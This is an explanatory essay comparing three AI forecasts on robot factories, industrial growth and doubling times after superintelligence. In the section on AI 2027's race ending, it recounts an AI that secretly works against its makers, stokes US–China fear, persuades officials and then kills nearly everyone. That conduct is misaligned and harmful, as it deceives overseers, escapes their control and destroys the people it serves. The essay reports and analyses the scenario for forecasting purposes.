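# How AI 2027, Situational Awareness and Machines of Loving Grace depict the physical economy after powerful AI

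## The three texts and the terms needed to compare them

AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform the best human experts at intellectual work. Even people who expect such systems soon disagree about what they would do to the physical economy (factories, mines, power plants, laboratories and the goods that come out of them). Three widely read forecasts show the range of views. In the scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), factories produce a million robots a month about a year after AI overtakes humans at everything. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), chiefly in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects robots to lag by a few years and the economy then to grow by 30% a year or more in the 2030s. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei expects up to a century of medical progress within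 a decade, but does not describe a robot economy.

### Who wrote them, and why

*AI 2027* came out on April 3, 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in mid-2024 in a public dispute. In 2021 he had written a shorter forecast of the years to 2026 that held up unusually well, and he founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel. His co-authors included Eli Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy organisation; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who knew AI hardware. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story.

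*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Its writers worked through one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The plot forks in October 2027, when a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers. The committee keeps using it in the "race" ending and stops in the "slowdown" ending. One of the writers told Lawfare that nobody controls the AIs in the first case and the committee controls them in the second, so the decision also determines who directs the factories afterwards. The group wrote the race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for the most likely route from the same fork to a world where humans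 stay in charge. They recommend neither ending, and their stated goal is "predictive accuracy".

The AI 2027 team thought its scenario was less likely than the title suggests. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander proposed reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", so faster than about four in five of the futures the team could imagine. Lifland said on a podcast in August 2026, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that a detailed forecast is less likely to come true than a vague one but gives people a specific hypothesis to work with, even if that hypothesis is improbable. Alexander also wrote that he and other team members expected AI to come later than in the story and automation to go more slowly once it came.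 The robot build-up is therefore faster than some of the people who published it expected.

Aschenbrenner posted *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), reported that it was 165 pages long and cautioned that it "relies on lots of speculation and projection". According to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he researched economic growth at Oxford, then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, and had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI. He therefore has a financial interest in his forecast, since a firm like that does well if AI advances as fast as he predicts, and probably also if other investors come to believe it will.

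Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness is an argument about strategy, aimed at the United States. It begins with a forecast of AI progress, then discusses the electricity that data centres will need, China's theft of laboratory secrets, and the unsolved problem of controlling superhuman systems. It also predicts that the US government will run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The economic forecast is a small part of the text. It is one of six things Aschenbrenner says superintelligence would bring, along with a decisive military advantage and the ability to overthrow the US government. He spends a few paragraphs on how factories would get built.

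Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he too has a commercial stake. He concedes that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise the benefits of AI. He wrote his essay partly because he talks so much about the risks of AI that people took him for a pessimist. It sketches a world with advanced AI "if everything goes right". A companion piece on what could go wrong followed in January 2026, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it a sequel. Of the five subjects the essay covers, he has worked as a scientist in biology and neuroscience, and he calls himself an informed amateur in economic development.

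In Machines of Loving Grace, Amodei names robotics, manufacturing and energy among the applications of advanced AI but doesn't discuss them further, because he wants to focus on the areas that most directly improve human life. The absence of robot factories from the essay is therefore not a prediction that they won't appear. The essay can still be compared with the other two because it gives a general account of what limits what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of hardware and materials research as well as the speed of living cells.

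### Powerful AI, superintelligence and two kinds of explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the intellectual work people do, but writers define it differently. Aschenbrenner's milestone, by 2027, is a model that can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Amodei finds the term imprecise and too associated with science fiction, so he says "powerful AI" instead.

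Machines of Loving Grace defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use the tools available to a person working remotely, including text, video, a keyboard and the internet. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when necessary. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware used to train it can run millions of copies, each thinking at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work on separate jobs or together on one. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". For factories, the most important part of the definition is the lack of a body, because the AI might design an excellent robot quickly, but someone would still have to make the parts.

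Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Aschenbrenner suggests that the gap between it and humans might resemble the one between an adult and a child in elementary school.

The route from one to the other is the intelligence explosion, rapid growth in AI ability once AI does the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and those machines could do the same again. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms make AI training about half an order of magnitude more efficient every year (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half of one is about three). Around 2027, he expects enough computing power to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human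 researchers. Sharing a limited supply of computing power for experiments would keep them from working a million times faster than today's laboratories, but he thinks they could still do ten years' work in one. Ten years of progress at half an order of magnitude per year is five orders of magnitude, a 100,000-fold gain. AI research happens on computers, so none of this requires robots.

Amodei agrees that powerful AI will probably help create even more powerful AI. But he expects this to affect the world outside AI less than one might imagine, because past a certain point factors other than intelligence determine how fast things change. His forecast therefore has no separate stage for superintelligence.

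An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical output once AI and robots can build more factories and robots. Binder (2026) describes the mechanism in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Today it makes little sense to double the number of factories, because there would be nobody to staff the new ones. Society therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out equipment. If robots can do the work, factories can make the workers too. An economy can then reinvest much more of its output in new capacity, and the growth compounds.

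Binder deliberately assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, only AI that can do human work at a competitive price. The intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion are therefore separable in principle. A robot economy could take off with AI no smarter than a good engineer, and slow construction could delay that takeoff for years after superintelligence arrives. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* both have the intelligence explosion leading to the industrial one, but they differ on how long that takes.

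### Three clocks

The forecasts count their years from different events, which makes the headline numbers treacherous to compare.

Amodei starts counting when powerful AI exists. He thinks this could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he does not argue for a date and writes instead about the 5 to 10 years afterwards. Aschenbrenner starts earlier, with AI that automates AI research. He allows about a year, or at most a few, to reach superintelligence. He then allows perhaps a few more years to solve the remaining software problems in robotics, test machines in the physical world, and build the first generation of robots before robots can build the factories. These intervals add up to a date in the 2030s.

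*AI 2027* uses calendar dates, so readers have to choose which date counts as the arrival of superintelligence. In November 2027, OpenBrain's newest system is already far beyond the best human genius at AI research and can quickly teach itself to exceed top experts in other fields. By mid-2028, it is "far beyond top human geniuses in every field". Robot production reaches a million a month by the end of 2028, about thirteen months after the first date and about six months after the second. Alexander's summary places superintelligence between the two, in early 2028.

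If powerful AI, in Amodei's sense, arrives about a year before superintelligence, then robot factories that appear one year after superintelligence would be about two years into his 5-to-10-year window. The two forecasts would then overlap in time much more than the phrases "within a year" and "within a decade" suggest. Calendar dates also need to be kept separate from the intervals between events. If superintelligence arrives in 2033, the dates *AI 2027* gives for it and for later events will have been wrong, but its claim about how quickly factories follow could still be right.

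### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year for final use. Economists usually quote its growth as a percentage, adjusted for inflation. Very fast growth is easier to picture as a doubling time, which is the time output takes to double if the growth rate stays constant.

The conversion is short. If output grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it has multiplied by (1 + g)^t. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives

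doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 30% growth, g is 0.30, ln 1.30 is 0.262, and 0.693 divided by 0.262 is 2.6 years. The same sum for four rates that matter here:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 20 years | 1.4 times today's | the world economy now, from the round figure in *AI 2027* |
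| 20% | 3.8 years | 6 times | a "dream scenario" for developing countries in Amodei |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | the figure Aschenbrenner gives for growth after superintelligence |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times | the robot economy in *AI 2027*, before it trades with humans |

Raising annual growth from 30% to 100% shortens the doubling time by about a year and a half, and after a decade it makes the economy a thousand times its starting size rather than 14 times. Aschenbrenner's 30% is the bottom of a range. He adds that several doublings a year are quite possible, and two doublings a year would be 300% annual growth.

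Aschenbrenner reproduces estimates by the economist Robin Hanson in which the world economy doubled every 860 years in the farming era, every 58 years once science and commerce became dominant in the eighteenth century, and every 15 years since the early twentieth. A 15-year doubling time corresponds to 4.7% annual growth, so even the baseline is open to some dispute. Growth has sped up before, but the last shift in that series shortened the doubling time by a factor of about four, and a move from 15 years to one would be a larger jump.

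The rates in the table also describe different economies. Amodei's 20% is for poor countries catching up, and he calls it a goal and "not what happens by default". The one-year doubling in *AI 2027* applies to a robot sector that starts small. If that sector began at 1% of the world economy and doubled every year while everything else grew at 3.5%, total growth in the first year would be only about 4.5%. The sector would take around seven years to match the rest of the economy in size. A robot boom could therefore be well under way while GDP figures still looked fairly ordinary. *AI 2027* expects the early stages to go faster, since its robot sector can buy from the human economy and take over existing factories.

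Binder counts physical output instead of converting his forecast into GDP, because machines that make everything, including more machines, would make goods exponentially cheaper. Statisticians can correct for falling prices, but to add robots to haircuts they must weight each by its price. When one of those prices collapses, the total depends heavily on which year's prices they use, a problem that doesn't arise when counting tonnes of steel or numbers of robots.

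Amodei's central forecast does not fit the formula because it describes a tenfold speed-up in the rate of discovery, with 50 to 100 years of progress in biology happening in 5 to 10 years. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would change millions of lives, but it may add little to GDP or even reduce spending on care.

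## AI 2027: robot factories within about a year of superintelligence

The economic boom in *AI 2027* starts before anyone builds a new kind of robot. In December 2027 of the race ending, OpenBrain's latest AI, Agent-5, designs software for government, business, the media and the armed forces so quickly that *AI 2027* compares it to the dot-com boom "compressed into a month". GDP is already "ballooning". No factory has changed yet, so the growth must come from software and the investment and spending that follow it.

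Agent-5 is secretly working against the people who run it, and it has its own reasons to want factories. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that an AI that means to get rid of humans first needs an industrial base that can run without them. An AI loyal to people would also want factories, because it could then cure diseases and make everyone richer sooner. The early build-up therefore looks much the same in both endings, though the endings differ in who benefits from it.

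### The build-up in the race ending

In 2028, Agent-5 warns the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and China's AI gives its leaders the same warning about America. Both governments want to arm quickly, so they create networks of special economic zones (SEZs), where they waive ordinary regulation and an AI centrally plans new factories and laboratories. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay and a share in the companies.

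There are few robots at first, so people build the factories. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them "in every detail of factory construction", because its designs are generations ahead of anything they have seen.

Most of the new capacity is used to build more manufacturing capacity, though some makes consumer goods and some makes weapons. The zones reach a million robots a month about a year after superintelligence, which the scenario's milestone table places in December 2027 for this ending.

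Trade with the human economy shortens the zones' doubling time, which would otherwise be about a year. A footnote in *AI 2027* explains that trade helps most at the beginning, when the robot economy is small and the human economy is full of equipment it can buy and take apart. Later the robot economy makes more of its own supplies and needs more than humans can sell it. By 2029 only a few niche industries still trade with it, such as finding old, unused machinery and selling it as scrap at collection sites.

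By late 2029 robots and factories have overcrowded the zones, and governments worldwide agree to new ones. The early investors are now trillionaires, so the AI has little trouble persuading anyone. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean, and it is growing too fast to avoid polluting. For about three months the AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. By 2035 its machines have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into orbit around the sun.

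### Car plants and the slowdown ending

The most concrete estimate of robot production comes from the slowdown ending. There, in *AI 2027*, the United States and China announce their zones in February 2028, two months before superintelligence arrives. OpenBrain's AI at that point, Safer-3, is already better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task and designs robots at superhuman speed. The United States makes about a million cars a month. The authors suppose that someone buys a tenth of the car plants and converts them:

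1,000,000 cars a month × 10% of the plants × 1 robot per car = 100,000 robots a month

AI 2027 doesn't state the last factor, the number of robots per car. One robot per car looks cautious by weight, since a car weighs about two tons and a humanoid robot far less. But a line that stamps and welds steel bodies can't make the motors, gears and sensors in a robot's joints without new machines and new suppliers. The calculation gives a sense of scale, and AI 2027 hedges its claim with "might be able to".

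OpenBrain, worth $10 trillion in the story, can easily afford the plants. According to a footnote, a fraction of a percent of its shares would pay for the factories it needs (half a percent would be $50 billion). The plants' owners also expect huge profits and compete to work with it. Alexander notes that in 2025 OpenAI was already worth more than all the US car companies combined, excluding Tesla.

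AI 2027 projects that robot production will rise from 100,000 a month to a million a month by the middle of 2028. That is a tenfold rise in four or five months, or a doubling every five or six weeks. The scenario doesn't later state whether the factories met this projection. In the race ending, production only reaches a million a month at the end of the year.

The "slowdown" ending may get its robots about six months sooner, although its superintelligence comes about four months later. The committee slowed AI research but not manufacturing. The interval between superintelligence and a million robots a month is therefore two or three months in the slowdown ending and a year in the other. The phrase "within about a year" covers both, and AI 2027 evidently doesn't calculate the interval to the month.

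The word "robot" covers a lot here as well. The million a month counts all the new kinds, including autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment. According to another footnote, many of them can't move around and are a new sort of machine tool. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. A million a month is 12 million a year, about twenty times those two together. But Epoch AI also counts about 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots. On that broad definition, the world passed a million a month before the story's robot boom begins, so the change in 2028 would be in what the robots can do.

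In the slowdown ending, robots match or exceed human dexterity for most kinds of movement by May 2028. They can walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, a test proposed by the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Large AIs in data centres control them over the internet, and a robot that loses its connection falls back on a smaller onboard AI that can handle simple jobs. There aren't enough robots to take everybody's job, and the Pentagon gets priority. In June, factories around the world are still running day and night with newly recruited human workers.

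A treaty with China then eases the arms race, and production continues. In 2029 robots become common, along with fusion power, quantum computers and cures for many diseases. Foreign aid and a basic income end poverty, even in developing countries.

### Why the authors think a year could be enough

Alexander sorts the usual doubts into two kinds of bottleneck. The first, mainly the limited supply of computing power, slows AI itself. The second slows automation, because factories take time to build and regulators take time to approve them. If both hold, AI progress and automation limit each other. AI gets a little better and automates a little more of the economy, including the chip factories, and the extra chips then make AI a little better. Growth speeds up gradually over decades.

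The AI 2027 team rejects the first bottleneck. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and Alexander credits them with about half of AI progress since 2020. If algorithms improved ten times as fast while the supply of chips grew at its old pace, overall progress would be about five times as fast, because only half of it would speed up.

Sceptics reply that researchers need chips to test new algorithms, and AI 2027 partly agrees. In its September 2027, 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at AI research than any human think at 50 times human speed, yet they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because they lack computing power for experiments. But AI 2027 argues that intelligence would help even with a fixed number of chips, for instance because the same researchers would think faster, and that many small gains would compound. The team also asked AI researchers how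 much faster they would work with many AI assistants and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. That is weak support for a fifty-fold gain, because the researchers were guessing about a situation none of them had been in.

If AI 2027 is right, AI becomes superintelligent before the physical economy has changed much. Alexander describes the result as "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged". Factories still take time to build, but superintelligence is working on the problem. If progress were gradual, slightly better AIs would be automating an economy that other AIs had already improved. The rapid start in 2028 depends on this order of events. If AI took ten years to get from human level to superintelligence, companies would spend those years putting moderately capable systems into factories, and robots would spread earlier but less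 suddenly.

AI 2027's main precedent for overcoming the second bottleneck is the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make aircraft and tanks and redirected raw materials and transport accordingly. Alexander's example is the Willow Run bomber factory, which was producing a bomber every hour three years after the US government asked Ford to build it. He attributes the speed to nearly unlimited money, strong government support, talented managers and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories.

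He then argues that a superintelligence would have all of these. It would have the talent, investors would be unlikely to turn down a share in it, and it could buy car companies. Governments would help because they feared falling behind. Alexander compares an economy that automates fully and grows by 50% a year with one that hesitates and grows by 25%. If they started at the same size, the first would be about two and a half times as large after five years. He therefore argues that delaying by more than a year or so would be "slow-motion national suicide". If officials still hesitated, a superintelligence would probably be better than any human lobbyist at changing their minds.

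Alexander suggests that superintelligence might convert factories in one year, since 1940s bureaucrats took three. A footnote in *AI 2027* estimates that conversion would go about five times as fast as it did in the war, which would cut three years to about seven months. *AI 2027* calls this "a reasonable guess" for a million superintelligences working together, but describes the estimate as very uncertain.

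AI 2027 is more specific about where the time would be saved. In the story, AIs watch every factory worker through a camera and explain exactly how to install each piece of equipment. Other AIs are on the phone with every actual and possible supplier, tracking the parts the factory needs or might need. AI 2027 cites Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who said that Elon Musk had built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. It argues that if one unusually driven manager can do that, a workforce of managers as much better than Musk as he is than the average manager could do at least as well. It takes Huang's claim with a "massive grain of salt" and says it would otherwise have projected much faster growth. The caution is justified, because Huang was praising a customer of Nvidia, which sells chips for data centres.

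Better management would help most when a project is waiting for a decision or a missing part, or when someone has to redo faulty work. These problems plausibly cause much of the delay in large building projects. Better management would help less while the machines that make other machines are still on order.

Alexander, who expects automation to go more slowly than in the story, admits he has only "vague heuristics" to set against the other authors' research. A more definite reason for caution is that Ford built a bomber another company had already designed and flown, while the plants in the scenario would have to make machines that had never existed. Wartime conversion also changed what existing factories made. It can support the jump from cars to the first few million robots, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens once there are no more car plants to convert and the robot economy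 has to grow by building its own factories.

For that later stage, AI 2027 uses a rough calculation about Tesla's Shanghai factory, which has 4.5 million square feet of floor and makes about 750,000 cars a year, or 1.5 million tons. It estimates the factory's weight from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. At that ratio the factory would weigh about 600,000 tons, so it would make its own weight in cars in about five months. AI 2027 concludes that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself in less than a year. The calculation leaves out the steelworks, mines and parts makers that supply the factory, which would have to double too. Researchers have since built fuller models of self-reproducing industry. AI 2027 also mentions plants and insects, which can double in weeks, as a hint of what very advanced machines might eventually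 do.

### The limits the scenario keeps

Physical work still takes time in *AI 2027*, which says that "The bottleneck is physical" once Safer-3 has designed its robots. OpenBrain has to buy and assemble equipment, then make the machines and robots and move them where they are needed. The scenario assumes that superintelligence shortens these steps without eliminating them, and the shortening accounts for almost all of the scenario's speed.

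Robots also need real-world testing. AI 2027 says in a footnote that the AIs need "substantially less" of it than human robotics experts would, partly because they have excellent simulations. It also assumes that by 2027 companies such as Tesla have built large fleets of robots and the plants to make them, giving the AIs far more data to learn from than anyone had before. This assumption is the closest thing in the scenario to an early test of its robot forecast. Humanoid production was about 16,000 worldwide in 2025, so the fleets would have had to grow very quickly. Epoch AI finds that output had been doubling every six months, but warns that the numbers are tiny and that most buyers aren't using the robots for productive work.

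Astral Codex Ten describes the zones as a second stage. At first, the AIs may have to use existing car factories, probably around Detroit, with human workers. These factories would be in an ordinary city, perhaps with small zones a few blocks wide. Later, the AIs get empty desert to cover with factories. Raw materials come from human-run mines until the robot economy outgrows them. By then, the authors expect the AIs to have found new deposits and better ways to process ore, and they suggest robots that mine the seabed.

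AI 2027 doesn't let intelligence remove every delay, and medicine is the clearest example. In mid-2028 of the race ending, new medicines arrive every week and pass through the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at an "unprecedented (but still excruciatingly slow)" pace. Drugs remain subject to ordinary rules, which factories escape because the government wants weapons. In the slowdown ending, superintelligent bureaucrats help the FDA, and the scenario no longer describes the process as slow. Neither ending explains how a clinical trial could end before doctors have seen what a drug does to patients over time.

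### The 2026 figures against the record

Before its story reaches superintelligence, *AI 2027* makes ordinary predictions that readers can check. Its figures for 2026 are $1 trillion for global AI capital expenditure, 38 gigawatts for peak AI power use worldwide and $35 billion for OpenBrain's annual revenue.

The revenue figure looks too low. Someone who had worked on the team's grading of the scenario wrote in a reply on Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the predictions and had pulled further ahead since the grading. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project noted that Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales, scaled up to a year) had grown tenfold a year for several years, though the team expected that growth to slow soon. Higher revenue makes it more believable that a leading AI company could afford to buy factories, but it isn't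 evidence of how quickly the company could convert them.

The label on the trillion-dollar figure is misleading. The panel defines the figure as the cost of owning all the AI computing hardware in use, which companies have built up over several years, so it would look far too high beside a single year's spending even if it were right. AI 2027 separately forecasts that yearly spending on data centres would double to $400 billion in 2025. One of the team's forecasters wrote in August 2026 that he was more optimistic about AI capital spending than he had been in December. This suggests that investment wasn't falling short of his expectations, but it doesn't settle whether the trillion was right.

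The 38-gigawatt figure is also hard to check, because companies announce the power they plan to use at a new site far more readily than they report their actual use, and planned data centres often open late.

*AI 2027*'s forecast about China was more clearly wrong. In its mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government nationalises AI research and sends most new chips to one huge data centre beside a nuclear power station. The team judged in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this hadn't happened. This also affects the factory forecast, because both governments in the scenario create their zones out of fear of each other. Without a Chinese effort on that scale, American officials would have less reason to suspend ordinary rules.

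### How the authors have revised their dates

The team has moved its forecasts later and then earlier again. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and had moved their superintelligence forecast to 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The next month, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measures it could quantify were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

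The team now tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By August, the team estimated that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, only a few months after the similar milestone in the story. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

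The August update also forecasts the date from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI made them twice as fast, a gain of 100%. He estimated that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 1,900%. Getting from 100% to 1,900% takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

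The starting figure is uncertain, though. The research group METR measured speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but said its method probably underestimated them. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of four times. If the true figure in August was 1.2, the same calculation gives a date about a year later. A third forecaster on the team thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. All of these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments.

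In the race ending, robot production reaches a million a month about 21 months after AI can outdo the best human programmers. If that gap holds and the automated coder arrives in mid-2028, production would reach that rate in the spring of 2030. But the gap may be longer, since the August update lowered the estimated probability of very fast progress from coding to superintelligence, on the grounds that companies must retrain their models to benefit from better algorithms. The team still expects fast physical growth. Even in its policy proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*, which delays superintelligence until 2040, the economy roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

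## Situational Awareness: an industrial explosion in the 2030s after a few years' delay

In *AI 2027*, the world goes from superintelligence to producing a million robots a month in about a year. Aschenbrenner, who published *Situational Awareness* ten months earlier, describes the same order of events but expects the robots to take longer. In his chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, AI first automates AI research, becomes superintelligent by the end of the decade, and then solves robotics, after which explosive growth spreads from AI research to the rest of science and industry. People run the factories at first, then AIs direct people who do the physical work, and soon afterwards robots do everything.

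### Why AI research comes first

Aschenbrenner argues that AI can change a great deal even if there are many jobs it can't do, because at first it only has to do one, AI research. An AI researcher reads papers, thinks of an idea, writes code to test it, looks at the result and starts again, all on a computer, whereas a biologist needs a laboratory and sometimes patients. AI research can therefore speed up while most of the economy carries on as before, and Aschenbrenner expects everyday services such as haircuts to be unchanged while this happens.

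Situational Awareness acknowledges that the last part of a researcher's job may be hard to automate. If AI does 70% of the work, the people doing the other 30% soon become the bottleneck. It therefore also gives a slower schedule. In 2026–27, AI systems that work as engineers but have blind spots make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast. In 2027–28, AI does more than 90% of the work and research goes at least three times as fast. The tenfold speed-up comes in 2028–29, along with superintelligence.

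The start of that schedule looks about right. On November 24, 2026, Aschenbrenner sent a 167-page letter to investors in the fund he founded in 2024, also called Situational Awareness. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of the letter, reports his estimate that AI as a whole is progressing 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it used to. He is assessing his own forecast, but the letter also cites METR's estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

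The tenfold step is harder to believe on the same evidence. The letter concedes that researchers with AI help may write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because chips are scarce. In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers would get at least ten times as much out of the same chips by avoiding bugs and running only worthwhile experiments. To reach tenfold with twice as many experiments, they would have to learn about five times as much from each one as researchers do now. This isn't absurd, since some of his former colleagues told him that avoiding mistakes and pointless runs could cut the computing power most projects need by a factor of 3 to 10, but their estimate was an informal guess.

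### Robotics as a software problem

Aschenbrenner writes that he used to think robots would hold everything else back. He changed his mind because he came to see robot hardware as "well on its way to being solved", which leaves the machine-learning problem of controlling it. Language models could learn from the whole internet, but nobody has a comparable record of robots moving things around. Developers therefore start with a model that already understands text and images, then train it further with artificial data, simulation and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). If they haven't finished by the time AGI arrives, hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers can take over the work, which is the kind they will be best at.

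The argument is stronger than it may look, because the shortage of data could result from weaknesses in today's methods. Aschenbrenner notes that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data AI needs, so much more efficient methods must be possible, and finding them is a task for AI research. A working control program can also be copied to every compatible robot overnight.

The argument is weakest on hardware, which Aschenbrenner asserts is nearly solved while offering little evidence. A robot hand that works in a demonstration may still wear out too quickly, or cost too much, to work three shifts a day in a factory. And a simulation of a robot threading a cable through a door frame is only as accurate as its model of how cables bend, which somebody has to check against real cables.

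He allows for some of this. His few years of delay cover the algorithms, physical testing (which is "fundamentally slower" than testing in simulation) and the first robots, but he doesn't say how long each would take. Work on the algorithms could overlap with the intelligence explosion, since it needs mostly computers, but making the first robots is ordinary manufacturing, with human workers and existing suppliers. *AI 2027* shortens this stage by converting car plants, so much of the disagreement between the two forecasts is about how quickly industry could build the first few million robots.

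Aschenbrenner imagines robot technicians that move at ten times human speed or more. In a footnote, he calls even this the "slow version", because superintelligence would do as much research as possible in simulation. To make the same movement in a tenth of the time, a robot arm needs a hundred times the acceleration, so it must exert a hundred times the force on whatever it is holding. That might be fine for a rack of closed test tubes, but not for a steel beam. Faster arms would also not shorten the hours a technician spends waiting for a reaction to finish.

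### From 2% growth to several doublings a year

Aschenbrenner says superintelligence could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, with economic growth of "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year", rather than a rise from 2% a year to 2.5%. He expects regulation and public resistance to hold back overall GDP growth, but less where governments remove the barriers, for example in military production.

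The forecast covers an enormous range of growth rates. At 30% a year, the economy doubles every 2.6 years and is 3.7 times its original size after five years. This growth rate is about three times China's in its fastest decades, and people could still recognise it as a very fast boom. At two doublings a year, the economy is 1,024 times its original size after five years. At three doublings a year, it doubles every four months. A planner deciding how many power stations to build would learn very little from a forecast this wide.

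Aschenbrenner's main historical support is Hanson's series of past doubling times, from the paper *Long-run growth as a sequence of exponential modes*. Aschenbrenner adds a final row for superintelligence, with 2030 as its tentative starting date and question marks for its doubling time. Hanson's figures allow a rough attempt at filling in the question marks, by applying each past speed-up to today's doubling time of 15 years:

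| Past shift | Doubling time before and after | Speed-up | Next doubling time if the speed-up repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting to farming | 230,000 years to 860 | 267 times | 3 weeks |
| Farming to science and commerce | 860 years to 58 | 15 times | 1 year |
| Science and commerce to industry | 58 years to 15 | 4 times | 3.9 years |

Growth of 30% a year would require a speed-up of nearly six times, and two doublings a year would require one of 30 times. Both are within the range of past speed-ups, but that range is so wide that repeating one could give a doubling time anywhere from three weeks to four years. The speed-ups also got smaller each time. If that continued, the next one would leave growth below 20% a year, which is below Aschenbrenner's range. The early figures are also rough, because nobody recorded world output in 4700 BC. Although the table is good evidence that growth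 need not stay at a few percent a year, it gives little basis for predicting what comes next.

Aschenbrenner explains the mechanism in a footnote, where he asks why we don't already live in "factorio-world" (after Factorio, a video game about building factories), with factories building more factories until they cover the planet. Like Binder, he answers that labour is fixed, so a new factory would have to take its workers from the old ones. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Robots would remove the limit, and Aschenbrenner pictures robot factories quickly covering the Nevada desert.

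This explains why growth could compound, but not how fast. The speed depends on how long a factory, its robots and all its suppliers would take to duplicate themselves, which Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate. *AI 2027* does attempt a rough calculation, based on the weight of Tesla's Shanghai plant. Aschenbrenner says his growth rates follow "fairly straightforwardly" from economists' models. That is true of models that let machines replace all human labour, but anyone using them still has to specify how long things take to build.

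### The trillion-dollar cluster

Aschenbrenner is much more specific about the construction that comes before superintelligence. Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* extends the trend in training clusters, the groups of chips that companies use to train a single AI. The computing power that goes into training had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold every two years. He assumes that it keeps doing so, and that total AI investment grows more slowly, doubling every year:

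| Year | Power of the largest cluster | Its cost | World AI investment that year | Power for all AI, compared with US electricity output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 megawatts | billions of dollars | $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | 1 gigawatt | tens of billions | $500 billion | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 gigawatts | hundreds of billions | $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | 100 gigawatts | over $1 trillion | $8 trillion | 100% |

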